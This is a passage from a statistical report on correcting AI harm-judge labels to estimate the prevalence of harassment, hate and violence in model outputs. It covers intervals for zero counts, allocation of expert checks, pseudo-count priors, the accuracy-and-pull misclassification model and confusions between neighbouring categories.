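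Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, describe this collapse for benchmarks on which a model gets every question right or every question wrong. In their simulations of benchmarks with up to 100 questions, standard and bootstrap intervals both contained the true accuracy too rarely. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Rare harms are a much harder case, because the simulations drew true accuracies evenly from 0 to 1. For the rate of hate among 200 no-harm labels, the standard interval shrinks to exactly zero in 71% of samples, so it can contain the true rate at most 29% of the time.

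A better interval comes from considering which rates could plausibly produce no cases. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding nothing in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n.

By the "rule of three", finding no hate in 200 checks gives an upper 95% limit of 1.5% of the no-harm labels, or 1.3% of the whole target set. The evaluator can therefore report that the judge may have missed up to 1.3 percentage points of hate, on top of the roughly 2.85% that experts found under the other labels. Lowering that limit to 0.3 points, a tenth of the true hate share, would take about 870 checks, all finding no hate.

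The rule is an approximation for samples larger than about 30. If the judge labelled none of nine hateful outputs as violence, the rule gives an upper limit of 33%, while the exact limit is 28%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, both of which also work when the count isn't zero. For zero cases in 200, their upper limits are 1.9% and 1.8%, slightly higher than the rule's 1.5% because a two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit.

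The Bayesian posterior mean is a poor point estimate for rare harms. With no hate found in 200 checks, it is 0.5%, about three times the true rate, because the uniform prior gives a 50% hate rate the same weight as a 0.1% rate. Lee and colleagues handle a similar problem by adding one correct and one incorrect label to the counts for each of the judge's error rates when they calculate the interval, but they leave the point estimate unchanged.

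Zeros also affect the interpretation of Korn's results. The judge correctly identified all 16 answers that pointed out a contradiction, but it also gave that label to 17 others. Korn concludes that the reported rates for this category are upper bounds and that the true rates are about half as high. This is true only if the judge misses almost none of these answers. According to the human labels, it missed none among the other 351 answers, so the upper limit on the share missed there is 3/351, or 0.9%. For the simplest system without an attack, the judge reported a rate of 2.2%. Halving it gives 1.1%, but missed cases could add another 0.8 points, which would bring the true rate close to the reported one. The limit may be higher because the 384 answers come from at most 41 questions and so aren't independent.

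### How should experts divide their labels?

In a random sample of 300 outputs, the judge calls about 262 harmless and only 11 hate. Stratifying the sample by the judge's label avoids this imbalance. Having experts check 75 outputs per label lowers the standard error of the hate share from 0.79 to 0.53 points. A random sample would need about 670 expert-labeled outputs to reach the same precision.

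The best division follows from the variance formula. If the judge's shares r are exact, the variance of the hate share is

Σ_a r_a² S_a² / m_a,

where m_a is the number of outputs checked with label a, and S_a = √(B_Ha(1 − B_Ha)) measures how much outputs with that label vary in whether they are hateful. One more check reduces the variance by about r_a²S_a²/m_a². If this were larger for one label than for another, moving a check to the first label would lower the total. At the optimum, the reduction must be equal for all labels, so m_a has to be proportional to r_a × S_a. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. For 300 checks, it gives:

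| Judge's label | Share r | Variation S | r × S | Outputs to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.8725 | 0.041 | 0.0361 | 133 |
| A | 0.0625 | 0.325 | 0.0203 | 75 |
| H | 0.0370 | 0.499 | 0.0185 | 68 |
| V | 0.0280 | 0.225 | 0.0063 | 23 |

The standard error is the sum of the fourth column divided by √300, or 0.47 points. Without the judge, experts would need to read more than 1,300 random outputs to reach that precision. The no-harm label gets the most checks despite its low variation because it covers so much of the target set. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that unequal review rates save the most work when the judge is much more reliable in one group than in another and the reliable group is large. A harm taxonomy usually meets both conditions.

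These standard errors describe the average over many samples, and a single sample can be misleading. With 75 checks per label, 88% of samples contain no hate among the no-harm labels. In those samples, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.33 points instead of 0.53. In the other 12%, the first hateful output found adds 1.16 points to the estimate. When 75 checks find no hate, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3.5 points of missed hate, which is more than the entire true share. Checking equal numbers per label is efficient if the judge rarely misses hate, but 75 checks of no-harm labels are too few to establish that it rarely does.

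### The best division depends on the category

The same 300 checks have to serve every category, and each has its own optimum:

| Share to estimate | Random sample | 75 per label | Best division | Best division (N, A, H, V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 165, 78, 37, 20 |
| Hate | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 133, 75, 68, 23 |
| Violence | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 172, 45, 25, 58 |
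| All harm together | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 180, 59, 33, 27 |

The first three columns of numbers are standard errors in percentage points. Checking 75 outputs per label makes the estimate of the hate rate much more precise but doesn't improve the estimate of the total harm rate. About 1% of the outputs labelled no harm contain some harm, and 75 checks are too few to measure that rate well.

One compromise is to minimize the sum of the variances for the three harms, which gives 155, 70, 44 and 31 checks. The standard errors are 0.70 for harassment, 0.48 for hate and 0.45 for violence, all within 0.03 points of the lowest possible. An evaluator who cares most about violence can give its variance more weight in the sum, which moves checks towards the violence label.

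The effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would wrongly discourage these designs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses it to detect precision lost through very unequal weights. It equals (Σ a_i)²/Σ a_i², where a_i is the weight of output i. For 75 checks per label, it comes to 98, as if two thirds of the checks were wasted. But it doesn't account for how little outputs with a no-harm label vary in whether they are hateful, so it can't replace the variance formula for a specific category.

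### Planning without knowing the error rates

Neyman allocation depends on B, which the evaluator hasn't measured yet. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) solves this problem in two stages when auditing the accuracy of model outputs. Experts first check 10 outputs in each group, and the results determine where the remaining checks go. Before calculating each group's variation, the method adds half a correct output and half an incorrect one. Otherwise, a group whose first 10 outputs were all correct or all incorrect would have an estimated variation of zero and get no further checks.

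Adding half a case is too strong an adjustment for rare harms. Ten outputs labelled no harm will almost certainly contain no hate, so the adjusted estimate of the hate rate is 0.5/11, or 4.5%, when the true rate is 0.17%. If the other pilots are close to average, the no-harm label then receives about 80% of the remaining checks, nearly the same share as in a random sample. Even if the evaluator includes the pilot outputs in the final estimate, its standard error is about 0.56 points, slightly larger than with 75 checks per label. A rough estimate of the miss rate from an earlier validation of the judge would be a better starting point than ten outputs.

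Another approach predicts the variation from the judge's own scores, without a pilot. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) warns that such a rule can give too few checks to a group that still contributes substantial uncertainty. For harm estimates, the group most at risk is the items the judge labels as no-harm. If the judge confidently labels coded hate as harmless, that group would look uniform, and the evaluator would assign expert checks to other groups.

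A minimum for every label protects against this, but it has to be reasonably large. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) checked one of its judges on 97 responses, divided by predicted category and method into 12 groups of 3 to 20. If the judge is right on all three responses in a group, the Wilson interval for its precision still extends down to 44%. Groups this small can be useful for an average across groups, but not for correcting a single category.

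### Splitting the no-harm label

Missed harm is probably not spread evenly among the outputs that the judge passes. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, recommends splitting a large group according to where errors are likely. Missed deforestation usually lies close to mapped deforestation, so geographers draw a buffer around the mapped clearings and sample it separately. An error found in the buffer then represents only a small area.

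An AI judge's confidence score could serve as the buffer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) already divides outputs by the judge's confidence when estimating scores. Suppose the least confident tenth of the no-harm labels contains 12 of the 15 missed hateful outputs. The best division of 300 checks assigns 43 to this borderline group and 65 to the rest of the no-harm labels. The standard error for hate falls from 0.47 to 0.41 points, and each missed hateful output found in the borderline group adds only 0.2 points to the estimate.

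The improvement is modest because three hateful outputs remain among the 7,850 confident labels. Finding one would add 1.2 points to the estimate, though the chance of that is only about 2.5%. If the judge's confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, the split gains nothing but does no harm to the average estimate. The split can therefore be based on a guess about where the judge errs, such as on sensitive topics or on outputs that a second judge flagged.

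### What constructed examples can add

Evaluators can rarely sample by true category, because nobody knows an output's true category until an expert reads it. To find 75 violent outputs by random sampling, experts would have to read about 3,750 outputs. They would need to read only about 140 if they looked just at outputs the judge labelled violence, but they would then find only violent outputs that the judge had labelled correctly, and the violence column would show no errors. Lee and colleagues' allocation rule starts with ten pilot examples of each true label, so it is practical only when the evaluator has a separate supply of examples.

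Evaluators can get more examples of a rare harm by writing them or prompting a model to produce them. With 250 constructed examples of hate instead of nine natural ones, the standard error of the judge's rate of correct hate labels falls from 16 percentage points to 3. The cells for hate labelled no harm and hate labelled violence would each hold about 12 examples instead of fewer than one.

Constructed examples can also replace the least informative part of the predictive-value method. Hateful outputs with any harm label make up 0.75 + 1.95 + 0.15 = 2.85% of the target set, and experts can estimate this share efficiently by checking only outputs with those three labels. If constructed examples show that the judge passes 5% of hateful outputs as harmless, the total is

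t_H = 2.85% / (1 − 0.05) = 3.0%.

With 300 checks on the three harm labels and 250 constructed examples, the standard error is about 0.28 points, compared with 0.47 for the best division across all four labels. The evaluator still measures the mix of harms directly, and only the miss rate comes from constructed data.

But suppose the system's real hate is subtler than the constructed examples and the judge passes 20% of it. Experts would then find 2.4% under the harm labels, and dividing by 0.95 would give 2.5% instead of 3%. Constructed harmless examples can also mislead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that false positives are rarely innocuous and usually lie close to the policy line, so a set of plainly innocent outputs would understate the false-positive rate.

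Experts therefore still need to check some real no-harm labels, but detecting such a problem takes many checks. At a miss rate of 20%, about 0.7% of the items labeled no-harm would be hateful, and experts would have to read about 435 of them to be 95% sure of finding at least one hateful item.

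## Can assumptions about the error pattern replace missing validation data?

Assumptions can replace some of the missing validation data. An evaluator with only six violent outputs in the validation set can't measure how often the judge labels violence as hate, but can assume that the judge makes much the same mistakes there as in other categories. This assumption helps to estimate which wrong labels the judge assigns, but it helps much less in estimating how often the judge is right, which is usually the larger source of uncertainty.

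### Adding imaginary cases

The simplest approach is to add imaginary cases, or pseudo-counts, to each column of the validation table. If experts found m outputs in a category and the judge gave x_i of them label i, adding α_i imaginary cases to each cell gives the estimate

(x_i + α_i) / (m + Σ_l α_l).

In Bayesian terms, this is the posterior mean under a Dirichlet prior, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that sum to 1. The relative sizes of the α_i give the shares the evaluator expects in the column, and the sum of the α_i is the number of cases that expectation counts for.

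Suppose the judge labelled five of the six violent outputs as violence and one as harassment. A uniform prior adds one case to each of the four labels. Another prior could follow the judge's usual errors. In the running example, the judge correctly labels 68% of harassing and hateful outputs taken together, and its wrong labels, excluding violence, are spread almost evenly over no harm, harassment and hate. This second prior also adds four cases, with 68% of their weight on violence and the rest split almost evenly over the other three labels.

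| Judge's label | Observed | No prior | Uniform prior | Judge's usual errors | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| A | 1 | 17% | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| H | 0 | 0% | 10% | 4% | 5% |
| V | 5 | 83% | 60% | 77% | 75% |

Both priors fill the empty cells, but the uniform one also lowers the estimated rate of correct labels from 83% to 60%. The drop is much larger with more categories. For a judge with 13 labels, the same six outputs would give a correct rate of 6/19, or 32%, and the uniform prior would assign 58% of violent outputs to 11 kinds of error that nobody has observed. The prior based on the judge's usual errors would still give 77%, because its total weight stays at four cases regardless of the number of labels.

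Choosing a prior for the large no-harm column requires just as much care. If experts label 300 random outputs and every count equals its expected value, a uniform prior that adds one case to each cell raises the estimated rate at which the judge labels harmless outputs as violence from 1% to 1.35%. This increase matters because 90% of outputs are harmless. Using the prior on all four columns changes the estimates from 5% harassment, 3% hate and 2% violence to 5.4%, 2.6% and 1.4%.

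An evaluator who doesn't know which errors the judge usually makes can first estimate how often its labels are correct, then divide the estimated error rate among the wrong labels. The judge labeled five of the six violent outputs correctly. Adding half a case each to "right" and "wrong" gives an estimate of 5.5/7, or 79%, whether there are four labels or 13.

### Ordered and grouped categories

If the categories are levels of severity, most errors should fall on a neighbouring level. A banded matrix can set the rates of all larger errors to zero. With six levels, this leaves 10 free error rates instead of 30. Lee and colleagues suggest this structure for ordered labels but don't test it.

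"No harm" may not behave like the lowest level of severity. A news report about a massacre is harmless, but a judge may rate it as severe. Suppose 90% of outputs are harmless and the judge labels 0.5% of them severe. Suppose also that 0.5% of outputs are truly severe and the judge recognizes 80% of those. It would then label 0.85% of outputs severe. A banded matrix assumes that the judge never labels harmless outputs severe, so the corrected share would be 0.85/0.80, or about 1.1%, more than twice the true figure. It is safer to leave the no-harm column unrestricted and to give distant errors small pseudo-counts instead of forbidding them.

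When categories are grouped under common headings, a block matrix has a separate rate for each error within a group but a single rate for all errors from one group to another. With 12 harms in four groups of three, plus a no-harm category, this reduces the number of error rates to estimate from 156 to 44.

If we group harassment with hate in the running example, part of this assumption holds, because the judge labels 5% of each as violence. But it labels 2% of harmless outputs as harassment and 1% as hate, and 10% of violent outputs as harassment and 5% as hate. It therefore mislabels outputs from outside the group as harassment twice as often as hate, and a block matrix cannot represent that difference.

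### Accuracy and pull

Pramanik and colleagues built a model around such preferences because so many cells in their cause-of-death tables were empty. They posted it in 2023 and published it in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025.

The model assumes that the classifier assigns a label in two steps. If the true category is j, it recognizes the category outright with probability a_j, the intrinsic accuracy. Otherwise, it picks a label at random, and the probability of picking label i is that label's pull, ρ_i, whatever the true category. The pulls sum to 1. In this report's notation,

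M_jj = a_j + (1 − a_j)ρ_j,

M_ij = (1 − a_j)ρ_i for i ≠ j.

The first formula has two terms because the random pick is sometimes right. Suppose a judge recognizes 70% of violent outputs and picks labels for the other 30% at random, with pulls of 20% for no harm, 40% for harassment, 25% for hate and 15% for violence. It then labels 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 74.5%, of violent outputs correctly, and labels 12% as harassment, 7.5% as hate and 6% as no harm.

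With k categories there are k accuracies and k − 1 free pulls, so M has 2k − 1 parameters instead of k(k − 1). For four categories that is 7 instead of 12, and for 13 categories it is 25 instead of 156. Errors in every column help estimate the pulls, so a cell can get a sensible value even if no validated output falls in it.

Pramanik and colleagues also prove when a matrix has this form. For any two labels i and l, the odds M_ij / M_lj must be the same for every true category j other than i and l. In one direction the proof is short, because the factor (1 − a_j) cancels and leaves ρ_i / ρ_l. In the other, constant odds mean that the wrong labels in every column are proportional to one common set of weights. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the pulls, and the accuracies follow from

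a_j = 1 − (1 − M_jj) / (1 − ρ_j).

For a_j to be a probability, the classifier must also label category j correctly at least as often as the pull alone would. The theorem is useful because an evaluator can calculate the odds from the validation table and check whether they are roughly constant.

### Do harm categories follow the pattern?

In the running example, they mostly don't. Each pair of labels can be compared in the two true categories for which both labels are wrong:

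| Odds of one wrong label against another | First true category | Second true category |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment : hate | 2 (no harm) | 2 (violence) |
| Harassment : violence | 2 (no harm) | 5 (hate) |
| Hate : violence | 1 (no harm) | 3 (harassment) |
| No harm : harassment | 0.2 (hate) | 1 (violence) |
| No harm : hate | 0.67 (harassment) | 2 (violence) |
| No harm : violence | 2 (harassment) | 1 (hate) |

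Only the first pair has constant odds. The judge is equally likely to mislabel a harmless output as hate or as violence, but it mislabels harassment as hate three times as often as it mislabels it as violence, because harassment resembles hate. The model can't represent this resemblance between two particular categories because it assumes a label's pull is the same for every true category.

How much this matters depends on the validation set. The next table shows the estimates from matrix inversion when an evaluator fits the model by maximum likelihood to a validation set large enough to make sampling noise negligible. The second system is the earlier one with 12% hate.

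| | Harassment | Hate | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system, true shares | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Model fitted to a random sample | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Model fitted to equal numbers per category | 4.6% | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Second system, true shares | 5.0% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Model fitted to the first system's random sample | 5.8% | 11.9% | 2.7% |
| Model fitted to equal numbers per category | 5.1% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

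The second row is exactly right even though the model gets most individual error rates wrong. The maximum-likelihood fit reproduces the total number of times the judge used each label in the validation set, so its mistakes cancel if the target set has the same mix of categories. When the mix changes, they no longer cancel, but the errors for the second system are still fairly small.

The worst result is the violence estimate in the third row, which is 30% too high and close to the raw share of 2.8%. In a validation set with equal numbers per category, nearly all the errors come from the harm columns, where the judge seldom mislabels outputs as violence. The model therefore gives violence a low pull and predicts that the judge labels 0.5% of harmless outputs as violence, when the true rate is 1%. Estimating the no-harm column separately and applying the model only to the three harms fixes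 this, giving 5.0% harassment, 3.1% hate and 2.0% violence. Harmless examples are easy to collect, so there is little reason to include the no-harm column in the model.

The model also improves precision only slightly, even though it cuts the number of parameters from 12 to seven. With 300 random outputs from the first system, the standard error of the second system's hate share is about 4 percentage points with unrestricted inversion and about 3.7 with the model. Most of the uncertainty comes from the rate at which the judge recognizes hate, and the model still estimates that rate from the same nine hateful outputs. The model improves precision more when there are many categories and most error cells are empty.

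### How shrinkage lets the data overrule the model

Pramanik and colleagues use the model's predictions as a prior for M, rather than forcing M to follow the pattern exactly. Through this shrinkage, each estimate falls between the prediction and the observed rate, and moves towards the observed rate as cases accumulate. The prior for the rate of correct labels has a weight of 2ω cases, and the prior for how errors divide among the k − 1 wrong labels has a weight of (k − 1)ω. Each cell also gets half a case, so the pattern has no influence if ω is close to zero, while M follows the pattern exactly if ω is very large.

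For hateful outputs, the model predicts that 62% of the judge's wrong labels are harassment, while the true figure is 71%. With ω = 5, the prediction counts as much as 15 observed errors. The judge makes only about three errors on nine hateful outputs, so the estimate stays near the prediction, at 61%. On 250 hateful outputs, the judge makes about 88 errors, and the estimate rises to 70%.

The method also estimates ω from the data. The prior on ω favours very small or very large values, so the fit tends towards "no pattern" or "strong pattern" unless the data support something in between. A single ω applies to all categories, which could be a drawback for harm taxonomies. If harassment and hate clearly violate the pattern, ω falls for every category, including those where the pattern would help. A separate ω for known neighbours would avoid this.

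### Sharing information between countries or AI models

A second layer of shrinkage links the countries by centring the priors for each country's matrix on a common matrix. The parameter ω_S controls how similar the rates of correct labels are across countries, and ω_R controls how similar the division of errors is. A country's estimated rates depend mostly on its own data when it has many validated deaths, and draw on the other countries' data when it has few.

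An evaluator could use the same structure for one judge and several AI models. Suppose the judge recognizes 65% of hateful outputs on average over many models, and its rate varies from model to model as much as the software's accuracy varied from country to country. In the newborn data described below, ω_S was about 12, so the common rate has a weight of 24 cases. If the judge recognizes three of nine hateful outputs from a new model, the estimate is

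(3 + 0.5 + 24 × 0.65) / (9 + 1 + 24) = 56%,

instead of 33%. If it recognizes 30 of 90, the estimate falls to 40%.

For a model with no validated outputs, the estimate is about 65%, with a standard deviation of 9 points. That uncertainty alone would give a 12% hate share a standard error of about 2 points. Borrowing M from one other model, with 300 outputs, gave a standard error of 4 points, even assuming the judge's errors were identical for both models. Pooling many earlier validations can therefore be more precise and better account for differences between models. But the new model has to resemble the earlier ones, and a model that has learned to phrase hate in unusual ways would not.

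### The evidence from cause-of-death data

The best evidence for the model comes from the data Pramanik and colleagues used to develop it, 570 newborn deaths that a program called InSilicoVA had sorted by cause. The odds of the program choosing one wrong cause over another were fairly constant across true causes. The average estimate of ω was between 75 and 400, depending on the version of the model, while the fullest cell in the country tables held only 57 deaths, so the data strongly supported the pattern.

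They also showed large differences between countries, with ω_S at about 12 and ω_R at about 5. Separate linked matrices were closer to the observed error rates than one matrix for all countries for 73% of the combinations of country, true cause and assigned cause. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the separate matrices were fitted to those same rates. When Pramanik and colleagues left out one country at a time and predicted its error rates, the single matrix and the separate matrices gave similar point estimates. The separate matrices gave better intervals for 55% of the combinations, mainly because they were wider.

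The priors also made some estimates worse. InSilicoVA never assigned congenital malformation, so the estimated rates at which it misclassified other causes as congenital malformation should all have been zero. The priors raised these rates slightly, and more in the country-level estimates than in the pooled ones.

In simulations with 50 deaths per country, linked country matrices did about as well as a single matrix when the countries were identical, and clearly better when both accuracy and the division of errors varied between countries. But Pramanik and colleagues generated the data from their own model, with parameters taken from the real deaths. The simulations therefore show that the method can find differences between countries, but they don't test how it performs when errors between neighbouring categories don't follow the assumed pattern.

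*Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger application, covering 1,379 newborn and 1,080 child deaths, three programs and seven countries. For newborns, the country-level estimates were on average 34–38% closer to the observed error rates than a single matrix was. For older children, they were 13–24% closer. The observed rates again came from the data used to fit the estimates.

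The pulls helped diagnose the source of classification errors. One program, EAVA, checks causes in a fixed order and stops at the first match. Of 61 newborns who had died of sepsis or another infection, 37 met its criteria for sepsis, but it assigned sepsis to only two of them because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list. A judge prompt that tells the model to choose the first matching category could create a similar bias toward categories listed first, which would show up as high pulls for those categories.

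The study then corrected the causes of 1,192 newborn deaths in Mozambique. With the three programs combined, the share attributed to infections rose from 26% to 58% (95% interval 47% to 68%), while the share attributed to prematurity fell from 29% to 12%. Such a large change is plausible, since the programs recognized only 12–22% of infection deaths across all the countries. But it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the error rates measured in the validation hospitals also apply to deaths in the community. Nobody had reference diagnoses for the deaths in Mozambique, so there is no way to check whether the corrected shares are closer to the truth.

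### Carrying the uncertainty in M into the shares

Treating an estimated M as exact makes the corrected shares look too certain. *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions* (Datta, Fiksel and colleagues, 2018) avoids this by fitting M and the true shares t together, as Ziegler and Czyż do. It models the labels in each true category of the validation set as draws from that category's column of M, and the labels in the target set as draws from the shares Mt. This gives a range of plausible pairs of M and t.

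In the earlier example with six violent outputs, the share of violent outputs that the judge labels correctly has a mean of 77% under the second prior, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The judge correctly labelled 150 violent outputs in the target set. This implies a total of about 167 violent outputs if the true share is 90%, and about 234 if it is 64%. A joint model includes this uncertainty in the interval for violence.

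A joint model can also revise M using the target set. When inversion gives a negative violence share, the joint model estimates a small positive share and a lower false-alarm rate than the validation data suggest. This is sensible if the validation sample overstated the false-alarm rate by chance, but it can also hide a real change in the judge's behaviour.

In some applications, Datta and colleagues had only 20 to 100 local deaths with a reliable diagnosis. They therefore also use a prior that shrinks M towards the identity matrix, which describes a perfect classifier. With no validation data, their method returns the raw shares, which is a poor default for rare harms. In the running example, it would leave the violence share 40% too high.

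In *VA-Calibration*, Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a related option in an R package, which replaces M with λI + (1 − λ)M, where I is the identity matrix, so that the corrected shares are all positive. They write that the software picks the largest λ that does this, but they presumably mean the smallest, because λ = 1 always gives positive shares and makes no correction.

For the earlier set of 1,000 outputs with a violence estimate of −0.74%, the smallest λ is about 0.42. The estimates become 5.9% harassment, 3.5% hate and almost no violence, while the true shares are 5%, 3% and 0%. Maximum likelihood was closer, with 5.2% harassment and 3.1% hate. Shrinkage does worse here because it changes the whole matrix to fix one small category, which weakens the correction for all the others.

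The package's more useful feature for harm evaluation is that it stores the estimate of M and its uncertainty as one Dirichlet distribution per true category. Other researchers can then correct their own counts without seeing the labelled deaths. A developer could publish a judge's error rates in this form without releasing the harmful outputs used to estimate them.

Users still have to choose a suitable matrix. Pramanik and colleagues correct causes of death assigned by physicians in India with the matrix for EAVA, because the two methods work similarly. The correction reduces the number of newborn deaths attributed to pneumonia from 38 to 16, out of 299. Correcting one AI judge with another judge's matrix would be equally hard to justify without some validation of the first judge.

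*Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (2020) extends the joint approach to classifiers or experts that split a case among several categories instead of choosing one. In harm evaluation, this could apply to judges that report probabilities and to outputs on which experts disagree.

### Use with AI judges

No published study appears to have fitted the accuracy-and-pull model to an AI judge. *VA-Calibration* recommends its package for any classifier with discrete labels, including language models, but both of its applications concern causes of death.

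The closest work with language models uses simpler error structures. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a two-category Bayesian model to repeated classifications of the same items. When some true labels are available, it puts a uniform prior on each of the two error rates. With two categories, each item has only one possible wrong label, so a uniform prior can't spread errors that were never observed across many wrong labels.

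*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) estimates full misclassification matrices only for human raters, using three possible verdicts and priors that favour correct labels. It describes each AI judge by a single number, the judge's preference for the answer in a particular position.

The bootstrap is a non-Bayesian alternative. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian tendencies in language models, corrects two-category rates and resamples the annotated examples along with the model outputs, so its intervals include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The bootstrap needs no prior, but it can't fill the matrix cells left empty when there are many categories.

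An evaluator who has a validation table with many examples of each harm can easily test the accuracy-and-pull model on a harm judge. They can compare the odds between wrong labels, then hide most of the examples of one harm and check whether the model predicts that harm's error rates better than pseudo-counts do.

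## What can be estimated when the judge confuses neighbouring categories?

When a judge often confuses two categories, an evaluator can usually estimate their combined share well, because that estimate hardly depends on which of the two labels the judge chose. The evaluator usually can't estimate the split between them well, because that estimate depends almost entirely on the judge's choice. If the choice is close to a guess, the split stays uncertain even with a large validation set.

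### Which neighbours do judges confuse?

In *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, Fetouh, Labib and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort Arabic prompts into seven harm categories. On 2,405 human-labelled prompts, it most often confused harm to others with self-harm, and it also mixed up bullying and harassment. It classified 90% of these prompts correctly, but the team had used the same prompts to choose the final version. Its accuracy was 79% and 77% on two blind tests, so errors on new prompts are probably more common than the misclassification matrix for the 2,405 prompts suggests.

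Failure categories can be harder to separate. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) examines wrong answers from systems with a long-term memory. In a retrieval failure, the system didn't find the relevant memory, while in a utilization failure, it found the memory but didn't use it correctly. A language-model judge and human annotators both labelled 200 wrong answers.

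*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) offers a comparison outside harm and failure. Several models sorted sentences from mathematical solutions into eight kinds of reasoning step, including "analyze" (drawing inferences about the problem) and "implement" (carrying out calculations). The matrices add up to 7,799 sentences, although the paper gives the total as 7,067.

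| Judge | First and second category | First labelled as second | Second labelled as first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic classifier | Harm to others, self-harm | 28 of 433 | 27 of 389 |
| Arabic classifier | Bullying, harassment | 12 of 217 | 14 of 322 |
| Memory-failure judge | Utilization, retrieval | 16 of 39 | 7 of 154 |
| GPT-5 | Analyze, implement | 225 of 1,407 | 15 of 2,666 |
| GPT-4.1 | Analyze, implement | 101 of 1,407 | 102 of 2,666 |

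The Arabic classifier's errors nearly cancel, at least for this mix of prompts, but the memory judge's errors leave it with 31 utilization failures where the annotators found 39. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both agree with the human labels on 86% of sentences, but GPT-5 undercounts "analyze" by 21% and GPT-4.1 overcounts it by 11%. An evaluator who switched from one to the other would see a large change in the "analyze" count even if the solutions stayed the same.

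Some judges barely separate two categories. *HINTBench* (2026) tests whether models can find and classify the constraints that an AI agent violated. GPT-5.5 labelled 17% of procedural violations correctly and about 16% as goal violations. It did not detect many of the others.

Three categories in the incident study by Lambros and Wilson overlap by definition: misinformation, weaponized use of a language model, and attacks that get past safety filters through images, video or audio. A deepfake video that spreads political lies fits all three. Misinformation ranked second in their corrected incident data but thirteenth in a survey of experts. Lambros and Wilson attribute part of that gap to incidents that would have fit one of the other two categories equally well.

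How much judges disagree also depends on the type of harm. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models to sort queries into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Of 300 queries about regulated advice or automated decisions, Gemma 3 27B called 13% safe and Llama 3.3 70B called 81% safe. On 56 queries about violence, crime and similar topics, no judge called more than 7% safe. The judges disagreed there about the boundary between dual-use and unsafe, and put between 6% and 35% of the queries in the dual-use category. The study has no expert labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

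Vishnubhotla and colleagues also checked whether each judge gave the same safety verdict on a response after it was translated into five other languages. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On violence and similar topics, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80. On advice it was at most 0.58, and for the judge Command-A it was only 0.09, even though its verdicts matched 98.7% of the time. The raw match rate is misleading because Command-A called nearly every response safe. A judge that called a random 99% of responses safe would match itself 98% of the time by chance.

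### Why the split is hard to recover

Take only the outputs that belong to one of two neighbouring categories and that the judge puts in one of the two. Suppose it labels a fraction a of the first category correctly and a fraction b of the second. If the first category truly makes up a share s of these outputs, the two-category correction recovers s, with a and b in place of sensitivity and specificity. It divides by a + b − 1, so it enlarges every error in the judge's share by the factor

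1 / (a + b − 1).

This factor is 1.25 if the judge is right 90% of the time on both categories, and 5 if it is right 60% of the time. The correction enlarges errors in the estimates of a and b in the same way. Suppose the two categories are equally common, experts have validated 100 outputs of each, and the target set is very large. The standard error of s is 2.7 percentage points for the 90% judge and 17 points for the 60% judge. Experts would need to validate about 4,300 outputs of each category for the 60% judge to match the precision that 100 give for the 90% judge.

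For the Arabic classifier, the factor is 1.2 for harm to others and self-harm and 1.1 for bullying and harassment. It is also 1.2 for GPT-5's "analyze" and "implement", despite the 225 errors, because GPT-5 hardly ever makes the opposite mistake. For the memory judge it is 1.8. If that judge labels 30% of another system's retrieval and utilization failures as utilization, the corrected share is 47%. But the judge's success rate on utilization failures is based on only 39 cases, and moving it one standard error up or down changes the corrected share to 41% or 55%.

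As a + b approaches 1, the two columns of M become more alike and M approaches a singular matrix. Suppose the harassment and hate columns were identical. Their contribution to the judge's shares would be

t_A M_A + t_H M_H = (t_A + t_H) M_A,

which contains only the sum. If the sum is 8%, the judge would report the same shares for 8% harassment and no hate as for 8% hate and no harassment. Forbidding negative shares only restricts the answer to that range. The accuracy-and-pull model can't supply the split either, since it doesn't represent a resemblance between two particular categories.

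### Sums and splits in the running example

The misclassification matrix of the judge in the running example is far from singular. Among the harassing and hateful outputs that it gives one of those two labels, the judge labels 82% of harassment and 72% of hate correctly, so the factor is 1.8. The split between harassment and hate is still much less certain than their sum. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for 300 random validated outputs and a very large target set.

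| | Harassment | Hate | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Matrix inversion | 1.99 | 1.66 | 1.40 | 3.38 |
| Experts' labels alone | 1.26 | 0.98 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Predictive values | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.46 |

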